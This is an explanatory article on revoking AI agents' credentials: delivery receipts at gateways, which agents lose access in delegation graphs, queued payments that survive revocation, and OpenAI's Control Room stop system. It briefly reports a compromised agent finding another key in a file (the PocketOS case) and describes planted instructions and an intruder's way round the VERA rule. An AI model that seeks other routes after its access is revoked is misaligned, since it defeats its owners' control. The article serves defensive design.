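| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sending program has put a signed event in its queue |
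| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the event |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the event |
| C4 | Every gateway concerned has started to refuse the credential and has sent a receipt |
| C5 | No call covered by the revocation has changed anything during a fixed observation period |

They count a revocation as complete only if the issuer has recorded it, every gateway has reached C4, and C5 holds for every gateway. C5 needs separate evidence from the files or databases that the calls could change. A gateway's receipt isn't enough, because the gateway may have let a call through before sending it.

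The first four stages aren't enough to show that a revocation is complete. Suppose two revocations have identical records up to C3. In one, the receiver notifies all its gateways. In the other, one connection fails and a gateway keeps accepting calls. Anyone who can see only those records must give both revocations the same verdict, and "complete" would be wrong for the second.

To produce this failure on real machines, the researchers rented 16 servers from AWS. Eight were gateways. The other eight ran the issuer (Keycloak, an open-source login system), the issuer's database, two receivers, a file service, a second database for the agents' calls, a program that made the calls, and a program that caused the fault. Receiver A passed revocations to gateways 1 to 4, and receiver B to gateways 5 to 8.

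Each round used 225 calls, and each call would write a file or a database row if a gateway allowed it. In the normal condition, the researchers logged out a session in Keycloak, both receivers forwarded the revocation to their gateways, and the gateways refused all 225 calls. In the fault condition, a network rule stopped receiver B from contacting its gateways. Receiver B still accepted the revocation, returned a success code and stored the event. Its four gateways allowed all 112 of their calls, which wrote 56 files and 56 database rows. When the researchers removed the fault, the gateways refused every call again.

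The result was 112 of 225 calls (49.78%) in each of 30 rounds, and again in all 30 rounds when they were repeated on a second set of 16 servers.

That number follows from how they assigned the 225 calls, which went to the eight gateways in turn. Seven gateways received 28 calls and one received 29. The extra call went to one of receiver A's gateways, so receiver B's four received 4 × 28 = 112. A gateway that hasn't received a revocation still accepts every call that was valid before, which gives 112/225 = 49.78%. The result would have been 28/225, or 12.4%, if receiver B had served only one gateway, and 100% if it had served all eight.

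The researchers fixed the assignment and predicted the percentage before the run. The 60 identical rounds show that the failure is repeatable, and that gateways can still accept calls despite a success code and a stored event. The researchers didn't measure how often receivers lose contact with their gateways in practice, so the result doesn't mean that half of revocations fail.

#### The test with a live agent

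The 225 calls came from a fixed list, whereas a real agent reacts to what happens. The researchers therefore also used an existing test agent, MCPMark, running on the small model GPT-4.1 mini. It worked on ten file and database tasks, twice in each condition. The researchers revoked the agent's session after its first tool call finished but before it received the result.

When the revocation reached the gateway, the agent made 31 further calls across 17 of 20 runs. The gateway refused them all and nothing changed. When the receiver stored the event but didn't pass it on, the agent made 344 further calls across 18 of 20 runs. All went through, causing 145 changes to files and databases.

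The totals of 31 and 344 aren't directly comparable, because an agent may soon give up if its calls fail but carries on if they succeed. Some accepted calls also changed nothing. The agent completed its task correctly in only 4 of the 60 runs, which included runs with no revocation. The result still shows that an ordinary agent, with no attacker and no special instructions, will continue to change data after a revocation that never reaches its gateway.

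#### Receipts and a second route

Sending the event again may not fix this failure. In another of the study's tests, Keycloak treated a pushed event as delivered once the receiver had acknowledged it, so a receiver could not have collected it later by polling. The issuer needs to keep the event pending until the gateways' receipts arrive, or the gateways need another way to get it.

Liu and colleagues tested the second idea in their simulation. With interference on 20% of the paths, pushed events plus an independent repair route let through an average of 0.9 outdated calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways checked a shared log every ten seconds. The repair route needed about eight messages per gateway instead of six. At 50% interference it still let through only 1.7 calls but needed 9.5 messages. The researchers had set a limit of 8.1 in advance, so they count this as a failure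 of their proposal. A few extra messages would hardly matter to a firm with three agents.

The researchers also built a program that collects the receipts and checks for changes, and tested it on eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that treated C3 as completion wrongly passed the other seven. A rule that accepted gateway receipts wrongly passed five, and the full check wrongly passed none. Because they wrote both the program and the cases, this mainly confirms that the program follows its own definition of completion.

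The firm can adopt the basic idea without that program. It can keep a list of the gateways that accept the billing agent's credential, and treat a revocation as unfinished until each gateway has confirmed that it refuses the credential. It should then check the accounting records for payments made after the revocation order. The list has to be complete, because nobody will notice a missing confirmation from a gateway that isn't on it.

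## Which agents lose access when one permission is withdrawn

A revocation can reach every gateway and still cut off the wrong set of agents. The firm might stop the research agent when it meant to stop only the billing agent, or stop the billing agent but miss a helper that the billing agent had started.

The revocation scope is the set of credentials and permissions that one revocation ends, along with the agents that lose access as a result. The firm sets the scope by choosing what to revoke, and the right choice depends on why it is revoking access.

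| What the firm revokes | What stops | A typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Calls that use that token; the agent can get another | One phase of a task is over |
| One credential | Every call made with that key | The key has leaked |
| One agent | Everything the agent does, with any of its credentials | The agent is following a planted instruction |
| One delegation | The authority that one party passed to another, and whatever depends on it | The task behind the delegation is finished |
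| An agent and everything below it | The agent, its sub-agents and their sub-agents | An intruder controls the agent, or the user wants to abort |
| All agents of one owner | Every agent registered to a person, team or company | The owner has left, or an intruder has the owner's account |

The rows are ordered only roughly from narrow to wide. An agent that loses one delegation may keep access through another, but the same withdrawal can cut off agents further down the chain.

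After a key leaks, the firm replaces it and keeps every delegation in place. Withdrawing only one delegation would still let the thief use everything else the key allows. When a task ends, the firm withdraws only the permission it gave for that task. The key is still secure, and the agent probably needs it for other work, which cancelling the key would interrupt.

Subramanian and Sengupta give an example that includes both narrow and wide revocation. A coordinating agent called Atlas plans a holiday and gives a flight agent and a hotel agent tokens that let them hold seats and rooms but not pay. Once the user approves the plan, Atlas revokes those tokens and issues new ones for booking, with exact amounts. The user can also revoke Atlas's own token at any time as an emergency stop. If every token refers to the one it came from, a service can check the whole chain and refuse all the agents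 below Atlas, though longer chains take longer to check. MacGuire (2026), in *xChk*, describes an identity service already in operation where revoking an agent's access also revokes that of its descendants.

### Over-revocation and under-revocation

Over-revocation cuts off agents that should keep access, and under-revocation leaves access with agents that should lose it. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, an August paper on delegation between agents, measure both by counting. (The study of gateway receipts, by Liu, Yu and Zhang, is a separate paper.) If *S* is the set of agents that should lose access and *M* is the set that a method actually cuts off, then

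over-revocation = |*M* \ *S*|

under-revocation = |*S* \ *M*|

where the backslash means "leaving out the members of" and the bars count what remains.

If the firm's three agents share a key and it wants to stop only the billing agent, cancelling the key also cuts off the other two agents (an over-revocation of 2), while leaving it active lets the billing agent keep its access (an under-revocation of 1). The firm can avoid both problems only by using separate keys, which let it cancel the billing agent's key alone.

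Even when each agent has its own key, cancelling a key can remove more access than intended. Suppose the accounts and sales departments have each authorised the billing agent to read customer records, and sales withdraws its authorisation because its project is over. If the agent uses one key for both departments, cancelling it would also stop the work for accounts. Surapani and colleagues' comparison of credentials includes this among the limits of a static API key, which can't be tied to a task, a sponsor or a chain of sub-agents. The firm therefore needs a record of who authorised each agent's access and for what purpose.

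### Databases had this problem first

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976), written at IBM, describes a database whose users could grant each other privileges and let the recipients pass them on. It defines revoking a grant as restoring the state that would exist if the grant had never been made.

Under that definition, the order of events matters. In one example, user B lets X delete rows at time 20. X passes the privilege to Y at time 25, and C also grants it to X at time 30. At time 35, B revokes its grant. X can still delete rows because of C's grant. Y loses the privilege because, without B's grant, X would have had nothing to pass on at time 25.

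Later systems made other choices. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, added a revocation that doesn't cascade, so the recipient loses a privilege but the people they passed it to keep it. Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, then classified the options along three dimensions:

| Dimension | What it decides | Options |
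|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Whether those who received authority from the revoked party lose it too | Local (they keep it) or global (they lose it) |
| Dominance | Whether the revoked party also loses the same permission from other grantors | Weak (it keeps those grants) or strong (it loses those from grantors who depend on the revoker) |
| Resilience | Whether a new grant can restore the permission | Delete (it can) or negative (a recorded block overrules new grants) |

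Two options in each dimension give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of revocation.

*Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) uses two employees to explain when a revocation should propagate. One moves to another job in the company, so it makes sense for the people they authorised to keep their access. The other has abused their rights, so everyone they authorised should lose access too. A local revocation suits the first case, because the revoker reissues the employee's grants in the revoker's own name. If the firm moved the billing agent to other work, it could reissue the agent's delegations in the same way, and the helpers could continue.

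Resilience may matter more for agents than for employees, because a coordinating program that detects a helper's loss of access might delegate to the helper again within seconds. A recorded block would prevent that, but deleting the old delegation wouldn't.

Cramer and Casini's *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* identifies two flaws in the classification. A weak negative revocation contradicts itself, because it should both leave other grantors' permissions alone and overrule them. There is also a race condition in strong, global deletion. Suppose A has authorised both B and C, then carries out this kind of deletion on B's rights. If B has just passed the same permission to C, C loses access, even though A authorised C directly. If A acts just before B does, C keeps access. Agents can delegate many times a minute, so they would probably run into this problem more often than employees do.

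### Every chain of authority

VERA applies a weak, global deletion to agents. It represents delegation as a graph *G*, in which each agent is a point and each delegation is an arrow from the giver of authority to the receiver. Delegation starts from a root that everyone trusts, here the firm itself. Each permission needs its own graph, because the right to read invoices doesn't include the right to pay them.

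Let reach(*G*) be everyone who can be reached from the root by following the arrows. If the firm withdraws delegation *e*, the agents that lose the permission are

*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

or those reachable before the withdrawal but not after it. These are exactly the agents whose every chain of authority used *e*. An agent with even one chain that avoided *e* can still be reached along that chain, so it stays out of the set.

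Liu and colleagues don't present this as a new algorithm. A program can compute it by tracing the graph twice, which took them about 2 milliseconds for 2,000 agents. Unlike the IBM rule, this one does not depend on when each grant happened, so Y could still delete rows through the chain from C.

#### A shared specialist

Suppose the billing and research agents both use a third agent to read attachments, and each has given it permission to open files in the firm's archive. The attachment-reading agent has passed that permission to a translation agent.

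```
firm → billing agent  → reader → translator
firm → research agent → reader
```

The billing agent no longer needs the reader, so the firm withdraws the delegation from the billing agent to the reader. The firm's authority reaches the billing agent, research agent, reader and translator both before and after the withdrawal, because the reader still has its delegation from the research agent. No agent should therefore lose access.

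A system that cuts off the receiving agent and everything below it would stop the reader and the translator, so over-revocation is 2. Liu and colleagues cite the Agent Passport System, a draft standard by Pidlisnyi (2026), as an example of this design. They say it gives each agent a single parent. The method makes no mistakes when that is true, but it does make mistakes once two agents share a helper.

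The firm may be able to avoid most of this by giving the reader a separate token for each delegation. It could then revoke the token from the billing agent, and the one from the research agent would still work. The translator would also need two tokens, because if its only token came through the billing agent, it would lose access even though the reader kept its own.

#### A descendant in another organisation

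Now suppose only the billing agent uses the reader, and the translator belongs to an outside supplier.

```
firm → billing agent → reader → supplier's translator
```

The firm again withdraws the delegation from the billing agent to the reader. Its authority now reaches only the billing agent, so both the reader and the translator should lose access. But if the firm's system traces delegations only among the agents on its own list, the reader loses access but the translator doesn't, and under-revocation is 1. This mistake is easy to make because organisations usually administer revocation separately. For example, an OAuth token has to be revoked at the issuer that created it.

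The supplier also needs a way to check the firm's claim about which agents have lost access. In VERA, organisations sign the delegations they give, and each agent's operator signs a complete list of the delegations that agent has accepted. The firm can then prove its claim by sending an unbroken chain of signed delegations for each agent that keeps access and the operator's signed list for each agent that loses it. The signed list prevents the firm from making an agent look cut off by leaving out a delegation that still supports it.

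Checking such a proof took about 46 milliseconds for 200 agents and 464 for 2,000. A gateway would run this check when it receives a revocation, not on every call. The method assumes that the revocation arrives and that no organisation signs a false list.

#### Two withdrawals at once

In the graph with the shared specialist, suppose the firm withdraws both delegations to the reader at the same moment. Taken separately, neither withdrawal removes anyone:

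- Without the billing agent's delegation, the reader still has the research agent's.
- Without the research agent's delegation, the reader still has the billing agent's.

Together they remove two agents, the reader and the translator. A system that works out each effect separately and adds the results gets 0 + 0 = 0 instead of 2.

The mistake happens only if the system checks both withdrawals against the original graph, for instance because two servers handle them in parallel. The system avoids it by updating the graph after the first withdrawal, before handling the second.

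Liu and colleagues withdrew two to four delegations to the same agent at a time in 200 random graphs of 80 agents each. Adding up the effects of each withdrawal on its own missed at least one agent that lost access in about 21% of 39,991 cases. The number missed was usually small, averaging 0.24 agents across all cases, with a maximum of 5. They treat this as a corner case, which seems fair, but it's most likely when a firm withdraws many delegations at once after a break-in.

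### Why a list of current permissions isn't enough

The formula needs the full graph of delegations, but many systems might store only its result, a list of which permissions each agent has now. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a list isn't enough to determine which agents lose access when a permission is withdrawn.

In one example, an organisation authorises a manager agent, which authorises another agent to export data. In a variant, the organisation has also authorised the exporting agent directly. Both versions start with the same permissions. When the organisation revokes the manager's authority, the export should fail in the original version and go ahead in the variant.

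Many different sets of delegations can produce the same list of permissions, and their number grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose the firm delegates to agent 1, agent 1 to agent 2, and so on up to agent *N*. The firm and each agent can also delegate directly to agents further down the chain. These shortcuts don't change who has access now, but they can affect who keeps it after a permission is withdrawn. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, each present or absent, so at least 2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2) sets of delegations produce the same list. This minimum is 8 for three agents and about 3.5 × 10¹³ for ten.

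Storing the missing information takes little space, though, and the firm only has to keep the record instead of discarding it. One bit for each possible delegation is enough, so ten agents need 100 bits per permission.

It also shouldn't rely on an agent to remember the record. Choi and colleagues had two models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, keep their own notes as permissions were granted and revoked, and asked them whether an action was still allowed. The questions came in pairs with opposite answers, and a model had to get both right to succeed. Using their own notes, Qwen succeeded on 57 of 96 pairs and Gemma on 61. Using an exact record of the grants, Qwen succeeded on 94 and Gemma on 88. The space for notes was always large enough to hold the exact record.

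In a separate test, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in 128 episodes, and all eight took effect. In another 128 episodes, a gateway checked the true record and blocked all eight unauthorised actions that Qwen attempted. The episodes were artificial and involved only a few models, but the results support keeping the record with the issuer or gateway.

### 500 replayed workflows

To test the rule on agents instead of random graphs, Liu and colleagues used LangGraph, a framework for building programs in which agents pass work to one another. They used seven fixed workflows and 18 variants of a customer-support workflow, and ran each of the 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, producing 500 recorded runs, or traces. From these they extracted 2,000 cases of one agent passing a specific permission to another.

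In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent, and in 8 the sharing crossed organisational boundaries. The researchers then withdrew 1,960 recorded delegations one at a time and compared common methods with the VERA rule.

| Method | Withdrawals where it cut off exactly the right agents |
|---|---|
| Cut off the receiving agent and everything below it | 35.7% |
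| Do the same, but only within one organisation | 49.0% |
| Apply the VERA rule | 100%, because the rule defines the right answer |

In 320 of the withdrawals, the receiving agent still had authority from another source. Cutting the whole subtree wrongly removed that agent in all 320 cases, while the VERA rule kept it every time.

Both results follow from the definitions, because these 320 cases were selected for having a second delegation. The results confirm only that the software applies the rule correctly. The 20 runs of each combination were deterministic repeats, so the 320 cases appear to be 16 different withdrawals counted 20 times each, and the 1,960 cases appear to be 98 withdrawals counted the same way.

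The 35.7% is more informative because it is 35 correct results out of 98. Cutting the whole subtree removed too many agents for 46.9% of delegations, averaged over the 25 combinations. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 29.3% to 64.8%, because there were only 25 combinations.

The replay can't show how often this happens in real deployments. The researchers designed the workflows, so 13 out of 25 isn't an estimate of how common sharing is. They also withdrew every kind of delegation, whereas a real firm might mostly withdraw delegations at the end of a chain, where cutting the subtree does little harm. And they applied the withdrawals to recordings after the agents had finished, so the test doesn't cover delays or work in progress.

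Some evidence comes from code written by others, in 28 public LangGraph applications. Of the 47 graphs extracted from them, 31 had a point with more than one arrow leading to it. But an arrow in these graphs shows only that one step of a program can follow another, which can happen without any permission being passed on. The rule also doesn't apply directly to graphs with loops, and excluding those left 18. In these 18 graphs, cutting the whole subtree gave the wrong result for 54.9% of arrows. This makes it plausible that shared helpers are common, but a count of real delegations and revocations would be much better evidence.

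### When one surviving chain isn't enough

Under the VERA rule, any one chain of authority is enough. This works for a helper that several agents can authorise independently, but not for a permission that needs several approvals.

Suppose the billing agent may make payments above £10,000 only if both the accounts department and the security team have authorised it. If security withdraws its authorisation, the formula still lets the agent make these payments because the chain through accounts remains. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude policies that require joint authorisation, so the formula isn't meant for this case.

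Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, handle these cases by recording every smallest set of sources that would be sufficient. If the finance director can also authorise large payments alone, the billing agent's sets are

{accounts, security} and {finance director}.

When security withdraws its permission, the first set fails, but the agent can still pay on the director's authority. If a payment needs any two of three approvers A, B and C, the sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. Withdrawing A's permission leaves only {B, C}, and withdrawing B's as well leaves no complete set. If every set has only one member, as in VERA, any one remaining source is enough.

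Zhu and Wang also require the system to record which set the agent is currently relying on and to make a new decision before switching to another. Otherwise the agent could finish a payment that security had just stopped, because the director once authorised payments of that kind. Similarly, the shared reader may keep working for the research agent, but it shouldn't complete the billing agent's jobs on the research agent's authority unless someone has approved this.

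The 1976 database design had a simple way to give a grantor this control. Griffiths and Wade noticed that A could revoke a privilege from X, but Y, who had received it from X, would keep it if B had also granted it to X. A couldn't predict this, because A couldn't see the other grants to X. They therefore let users label a grant. If A gives X a privilege labelled "L1" and X passes it on to Y under the same label, revoking A's grant also ends Y's, whatever other grants X has. The firm could use labels like this for permissions that belong to one project.

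#### After a break-in

An operator may also want to withdraw access from more agents after a compromise. Suppose an intruder has taken over the billing agent, and the firm withdraws that agent's authority. In the graph with the shared specialist, the reader and translator still have valid access through the research agent. But the billing agent may have sent the reader documents with planted instructions, and the reader may still be following them.

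An intruder who knew the VERA rule could also prepare for it before being detected, by having the billing agent start a helper and persuading the research agent to delegate to that helper as well. When the firm cut off the billing agent, the helper would keep its access under the rule because its chain from the research agent would survive.

A better response would be to suspend the billing agent and everything below it, including shared agents, and then restore those that turn out to be clean. The negative revocations in the 2001 classification suit this because they block permissions without deleting them. Cramer and colleagues describe an undo operation that removes the block and any grants the system issued because of it. The VERA rule is still useful at that stage because it identifies the suspended agents that have authority from elsewhere, which here are the reader and the translator.

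Revoking access for the whole subtree may still miss some affected agents. Planted instructions travel in messages and documents, and the billing agent may have sent them to agents to which it never delegated anything. To find those agents, the firm would have to check its records of which agents exchanged data.

Revoking the whole subtree does little harm to a firm with a handful of agents, which might lose an hour of translation. In the random networks that Liu and colleagues generated, revoking the whole subtree wrongly removed an average of 5.9 agents when there were 100, and 79.7 in a more densely connected network of 2,000. A firm with 2,000 agents could accept such losses after a break-in, but not every time a task finished.

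## Work that continues after the credential is gone

Calls an agent made earlier can still have effects after the firm revokes its credentials, even if the firm revokes the right ones and every gateway refuses them at once. Suppose the billing agent calls the accounting service at 09:59 to pay a supplier £8,000. The gateway accepts the call, and the service queues the payment for its 10:30 transfer to the bank. At 10:00 the firm revokes the agent's key, and every gateway immediately refuses it. At 10:30 the accounting service still sends the payment, using its own login at the bank.

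The revocation window here is zero because no gateway accepted a call after the order. The revocation would probably also pass every stage from C0 to C5, because the agent made its call while the key was valid. Nothing checks the agent's key at 10:30, when the accounting service calls the bank.

Whether this is a problem depends on why the firm revoked the key. If it did so because an employee with a copy had left, the supplier should still be paid. If it did so because the agent had followed a planted instruction in an invoice, the firm would want to stop the payment, and someone would have to check the queue within half an hour to do that.

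### Four events that people treat as one

| What the firm does | What it then knows | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the task | The service has received the request | The service may finish the payment anyway |
| Ends the agent's process | That program has stopped running | The queued payment goes out, and a thief with a copy of the key can still use it |
| Revokes the credential | Gateways that have the news refuse new calls with it | The queued payment goes out, and the agent keeps running |
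| Makes sure that no further effect occurs | The agent's old authority can't cause another payment | Payments that have already gone out stay out |

The fourth row needs an exact definition of when an effect occurs, because a payment passes through several stages. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) counts an effect as done once the tool can't take it back by itself, such as when it hands over an email for delivery. By that definition, the payment happens at 10:30. Zhu and Wang's paper on long-running agents uses the last point at which anything checks whether the action is authorised. If the accounting service checks only when it accepts a payment, that point is 09:59 and the revocation came a minute too late. If it checks again just before contacting the bank, the revocation can still stop the payment.

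Payments are therefore worth checking a second time. This check should look up the agent's identity record rather than its key, because otherwise every routine key rotation would block the payments in the queue.

### What carries authority onward

Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can keep, pass on or exercise an agent's authority. The billing agent could leave behind several kinds:

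- **Queued jobs and retries.** If the bank doesn't respond at 10:30, the accounting service may put the payment back in the queue and try again an hour later.
- **Timers.** The agent may have scheduled a payment run for the first of every month. If the firm revokes its key in March, the run can still take place in April.
- **Webhooks.** A webhook is an address that one service calls automatically when something happens in another. The agent might have set one up so that each delivery notice from a warehouse triggers a payment to the supplier.
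- **Reservations.** The agent may have asked the bank to set aside £8,000 for a payment that another program confirms later.
- **Credentials derived earlier.** The agent may have used its key to obtain tokens for itself or its helpers, and these can outlive the key.

The last kind is hard to find when a helper is offline. In their paper on self-modifying agents, Zhu and Wang describe a descendant that misses its ancestor's revocation and later presents a permission it had stored. For the billing firm, this could be a helper on a laptop that was closed at 10:00 and opened in the evening. Nobody revoked the helper's own permission, so a gateway that doesn't check the whole chain above the helper will accept it.

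The firm can track down the other carriers only if each service records which agent created each job.

### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a standard way to run jobs that take minutes or hours. The server returns a task number, which the agent's program uses to check progress or request cancellation. MCP's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation request but doesn't require it to stop the work. The task may still show as "working" afterwards, and may end as "completed" if the work finishes first.

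An earlier version of the rules was more misleading. According to Model Context Protocol's *Class CancelMcpTaskRequestParams*, a server that received a valid cancellation request had to mark the task as cancelled, but was only advised to try to stop it. The task could therefore be marked "cancelled" while the payment went ahead.

A server may be unable to stop a tool even when it tries to. Model Context Protocol describes cancellation in its official C# software kit as a signal that reaches the tool's code and "propagates cooperatively". A tool will keep running if its programmer didn't write code to respond to the signal.

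The agent's program can also lose track of what happened, because it may delete its records of a task as soon as it sends the cancellation request. For ordinary calls that don't create a task, the Model Context Protocol says that the caller should ignore any reply that arrives after it has cancelled. If the billing agent cancels a payment a moment too late, that reply may be the confirmation that the money has gone. For payments, it would be better to keep the task number, check the task's status until it reaches a final state, and record late replies.

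A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol through which agents from different makers can give each other tasks. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes an operation for cancelling a task. According to *Method*, Google Cloud's reference page for this call, developers should expect no more updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation. The firm learns little about the payment from this, because an agent that has stopped sending updates may still be working.

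These rules are reasonable for protocols that connect so many kinds of service. A server can't promise to recall an email it has already sent, and if a protocol required that promise, servers would make it falsely. However, the acknowledgement doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

### Late effects in six agent frameworks

The same gap exists inside the software that runs agents. Khan, an independent researcher, tested six widely used frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, using small fixed programs without a language model. Each program wrote a line to a log when a real tool would have sent an email or taken a payment, so the log showed whether this happened before or after the framework reported a stop.

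None of the six frameworks stopped all work every time it was told to stop. A tool running in a separate thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest) could finish its work after the caller had been told of the cancellation. Some tools also finished after the framework had reported a timeout. Late finishes after a timeout are avoidable, since one framework doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt.

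Approval requests had a similar fault. In the five frameworks that can pause for a person's approval before an action, the pause stopped only the branch that asked for it. If the billing agent asked for approval in one branch while paying an invoice in another, the payment could go out during the pause, and a refusal would come too late to stop it. With real models in control, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which a model planned the two steps in parallel. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the fault didn't appear, so 215 in 1,200 is a poor guide to everyday risk.

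Khan built a separate gate that every outside action must pass through. It blocked all the late effects found in the tests and added about a millisecond per action. It can't stop an action that takes another route, and it wouldn't recall a payment it had already let through to the accounting service's queue.

### Proving that old authority can do nothing more

In September 2026 Zhu and Wang proposed a procedure for showing that one source of authority can no longer cause anything new. They call this state root-scoped quiescence. The "root" is the source, such as the firm's grant of payment rights to the billing agent, and "quiescence" means nothing can still act on it. Other agents, and work with a different source of authority, can continue.

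1. **Retire the old authority.** The firm's central record replaces version 7 of the grant, say, with version 8. From then on, the issuer refuses to create or extend any permission under version 7. Permissions that already exist still work at this stage.
2. **Place a barrier at each service that can still act.** The accounting service writes a barrier into its own log and refuses every later attempt under version 7. It issues a receipt for each action that it accepted before the barrier and that was still unfinished when the firm retired the grant, or that arrived after that. Each service has to order only its own events, so the services' clocks don't need to agree.
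3. **Account for work in transit.** Every job that passes from one service to another has a unique number. The firm needs a final answer for each number: the next service accepted the job, a barrier refused it, or it expired.
4. **Report the result.** The answer is "stopped" if all the evidence is complete, "not stopped" if there is known live work, and "cannot tell" if evidence is missing. Waiting longer never turns "cannot tell" into "stopped".

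The third step covers a case that checking each service separately would miss. Suppose the accounting service sends a payment job to a currency-exchange service. Before the job arrives, both services correctly report that they have nothing left to do. Comparing the number of jobs sent with the number received wouldn't be safe either, because one lost job and one duplicate would cancel out.

Whether the £8,000 payment goes through depends on when the accounting service last checks. If it checks again at 10:30, the barrier blocks the payment. If its last check was at 09:59, the procedure treats the payment as already committed. The service issues a receipt for it, the money still leaves at 10:30, and the verdict can still be "stopped". Zhu and Wang state explicitly that the verdict doesn't guarantee the reversal of anything committed before the barrier. The firm can use the receipt to identify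 which payment to recall.

#### Seventeen cases on one computer

Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation on 17 cases and got the outcome they had registered for each one. In the main cases, a separate program scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation, and then tried to carry out the action anyway.

- With cancellation alone, the late action went through in both cases.
- When the researchers also retired the old authority but placed no barrier, it went through in the one case they tried.
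- With the barrier as well, it failed in both cases. It failed again in two more, one after a restart and one in which a program was working from out-of-date information.

The barrier therefore made the difference. Two other cases lacked evidence, either because the service revealed nothing about its state or because there was no barrier, and both correctly ended in "cannot tell". A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to look valid.

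This tests whether the software follows its own rules. Everything ran locally, with no real service, credential or payment, and the "effects" were entries in a file. The researchers also prove mathematically that the procedure never wrongly reports "stopped", provided that several assumptions hold. One is that the firm has listed every service that could act. If it omits the warehouse webhook, for example, the verdict could be wrong.

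#### Services that don't cooperate

The larger obstacle is that each service must be able to list its unfinished work or place a barrier that stops it. If a supplier's system can do neither, the firm can't tell whether a delayed payment request is waiting inside it, because the system looks the same from outside either way. Zhu and Wang prove that no analysis of the remaining evidence can distinguish the two cases.

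An MCP or A2A acknowledgement isn't enough evidence for a "stopped" verdict, so the verdict for many of today's services would probably be "cannot tell". That is more useful than an unsupported "stopped", because the firm then knows which supplier to contact. A firm could start with the services that can move money or delete data, and ask each supplier how to list and cancel an agent's pending jobs.

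### OpenAI's 35 seconds

A company that runs its own models can also stop the model itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can halt a job's model output. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that this system stops output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. This is the company's own figure, and it applies to research work, such as training and testing models, not to the public service.

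The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the mechanism in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job has been stopped and, if so, refuses the request. A cache causes the delay of up to 35 seconds, just as a gateway's stored answers delay a revocation. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system fails closed.

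An agent making three calls a second could make 105 in 35 seconds. Calls can continue after that, because Control Room's refusal stops the model but not the program around it. If the model has already written a script that pays 500 invoices, the script can finish without further output from the model. The consequences would be greater for a billing agent connected to a bank than they are in OpenAI's research, where models are kept in sandboxes (closed-off environments).

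Revoking the billing agent's permissions makes the script's next call fail, but the model keeps running. It can try other routes, and may find somebody else's key in a file, as the PocketOS agent did. If an agent is doing harm, the firm should stop the model, end the program and revoke the credential without waiting for each step to finish.

None of these clears the 10:30 queue, and the billing agent can no longer clear it because the accounting service will refuse a cancellation request that comes with a revoked key. Delaying the revocation so that the agent can cancel the payments would be a bad idea if the agent is compromised. Before an emergency, the firm needs to set up a separate administrator's credential that can list and cancel the agent's pending payments.

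## Refusing calls from addresses that are not on the list

Revoking a key only helps once the firm knows that it has leaked. A source-address allowlist can block a thief's calls before then. It lists the network addresses from which a service accepts calls, and the gateway refuses a call from any other address even if the key is correct.

### How the gateway learns the address

Data crosses the internet in packets, and each packet has a field for the sender's address. The sender's computer fills in that field and can put in a false address. Forging a single packet is easy, but a call to the accounting service needs a connection, which the two computers usually open like this:

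1. The caller sends a packet that asks to connect.
2. The service picks an unpredictable 32-bit number and sends it to the address in that packet.
3. The caller sends back the number plus one, and the service treats the connection as open.

Suppose the billing agent's address is 203.0.113.10 and a thief writes it into the first packet. The service sends its number to the billing agent's network, so the thief never receives it and has a 1 in 2³² chance, or about 1 in 4.3 billion, of guessing it. On an encrypted connection, even a correct guess wouldn't be enough, because the thief would have to read further replies to agree on the encryption. An attacker who can receive traffic meant for that address, for example by taking over a router along the way, could still get through, but that takes much more than a copied key.

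The gateway often sits behind a load balancer or another proxy, though, and then every connection it receives comes from the proxy. The proxy passes on the caller's address in a line of text at the top of the request, usually called X-Forwarded-For. Anyone can write such a line. If a thief at 198.51.100.7 adds one with the billing agent's address, a typical proxy appends the real address to it:

```
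X-Forwarded-For: 203.0.113.10, 198.51.100.7
```

A gateway that reads the first entry will admit the thief. A safe gateway uses this line only when the connection comes from a proxy it knows. It then reads the entries from right to left and takes the first address that does not belong to a known proxy, here 198.51.100.7. For any other connection, it ignores the line and uses the connection's own source address.

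### One list for the service or one for each key

Allowlists usually give addresses as ranges. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, and the range 203.0.113.0/24 contains every address that starts with the same 24 bits. The other 8 bits can take any value, so the range holds 2⁸ = 256 addresses. A /*n* range holds 2^(32 − *n*) addresses, so a /32 is a single address. IPv6 addresses have 128 bits and need their own entries. If the list has none, the gateway may start refusing an agent whose network switches to IPv6.

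A service may keep one list for all its callers or attach a separate list to each key. Suppose the firm's three agents call from three different machines. A single list has to contain all three addresses, so the billing key would work from any of them. With a list for each key, the billing key works only from the billing agent's address, 203.0.113.10. An intruder on the research agent's machine who found the billing key in a shared folder could use it there only if the service kept a single list.

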